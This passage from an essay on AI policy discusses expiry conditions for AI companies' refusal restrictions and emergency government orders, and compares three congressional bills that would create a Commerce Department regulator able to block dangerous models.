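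To avoid such automatic renewals, an AI company should state in its refusal policy, in advance, what evidence would justify keeping each restriction. For a block on finding software flaws, the company might have to show every six months that no freely available model finds them as well. A block on help with nerve agents could run for years, because that help remains dangerous even if a rival model can also provide it.

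Emergency government orders could work in a similar way. If the June letter had been set to expire after 14 days, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons by June 26 to keep the order in force, or let the models return. Some evidence might have to stay secret, but outsiders with security clearances could examine it, as they did for the 1996 report. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also lacks proportionate remedies. In this case it could have asked a court or an independent panel to order the reported technique blocked while the model stayed available. The two sides eventually agreed on something close to this, after most users had gone 18 days without either model.

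### The bills before Congress

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for such a power, none of which has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

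The proposals differ in how early the government would intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft unrelated to the 1990s encryption bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

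Such a law would give the government clear authority to stop a release, so officials would not have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. Congress would also have debated that authority in public, as the 1996 committee recommended for encryption. But a regulator that must approve each model can cause the same problems as the old licensing offices unless the law sets deadlines, requires the regulator to explain its decisions, and lets developers challenge them in court. The proposals mainly concern which models companies may release, so users with a blocked prompt or a closed account would probably still depend on the company's own procedures. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and until then the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.
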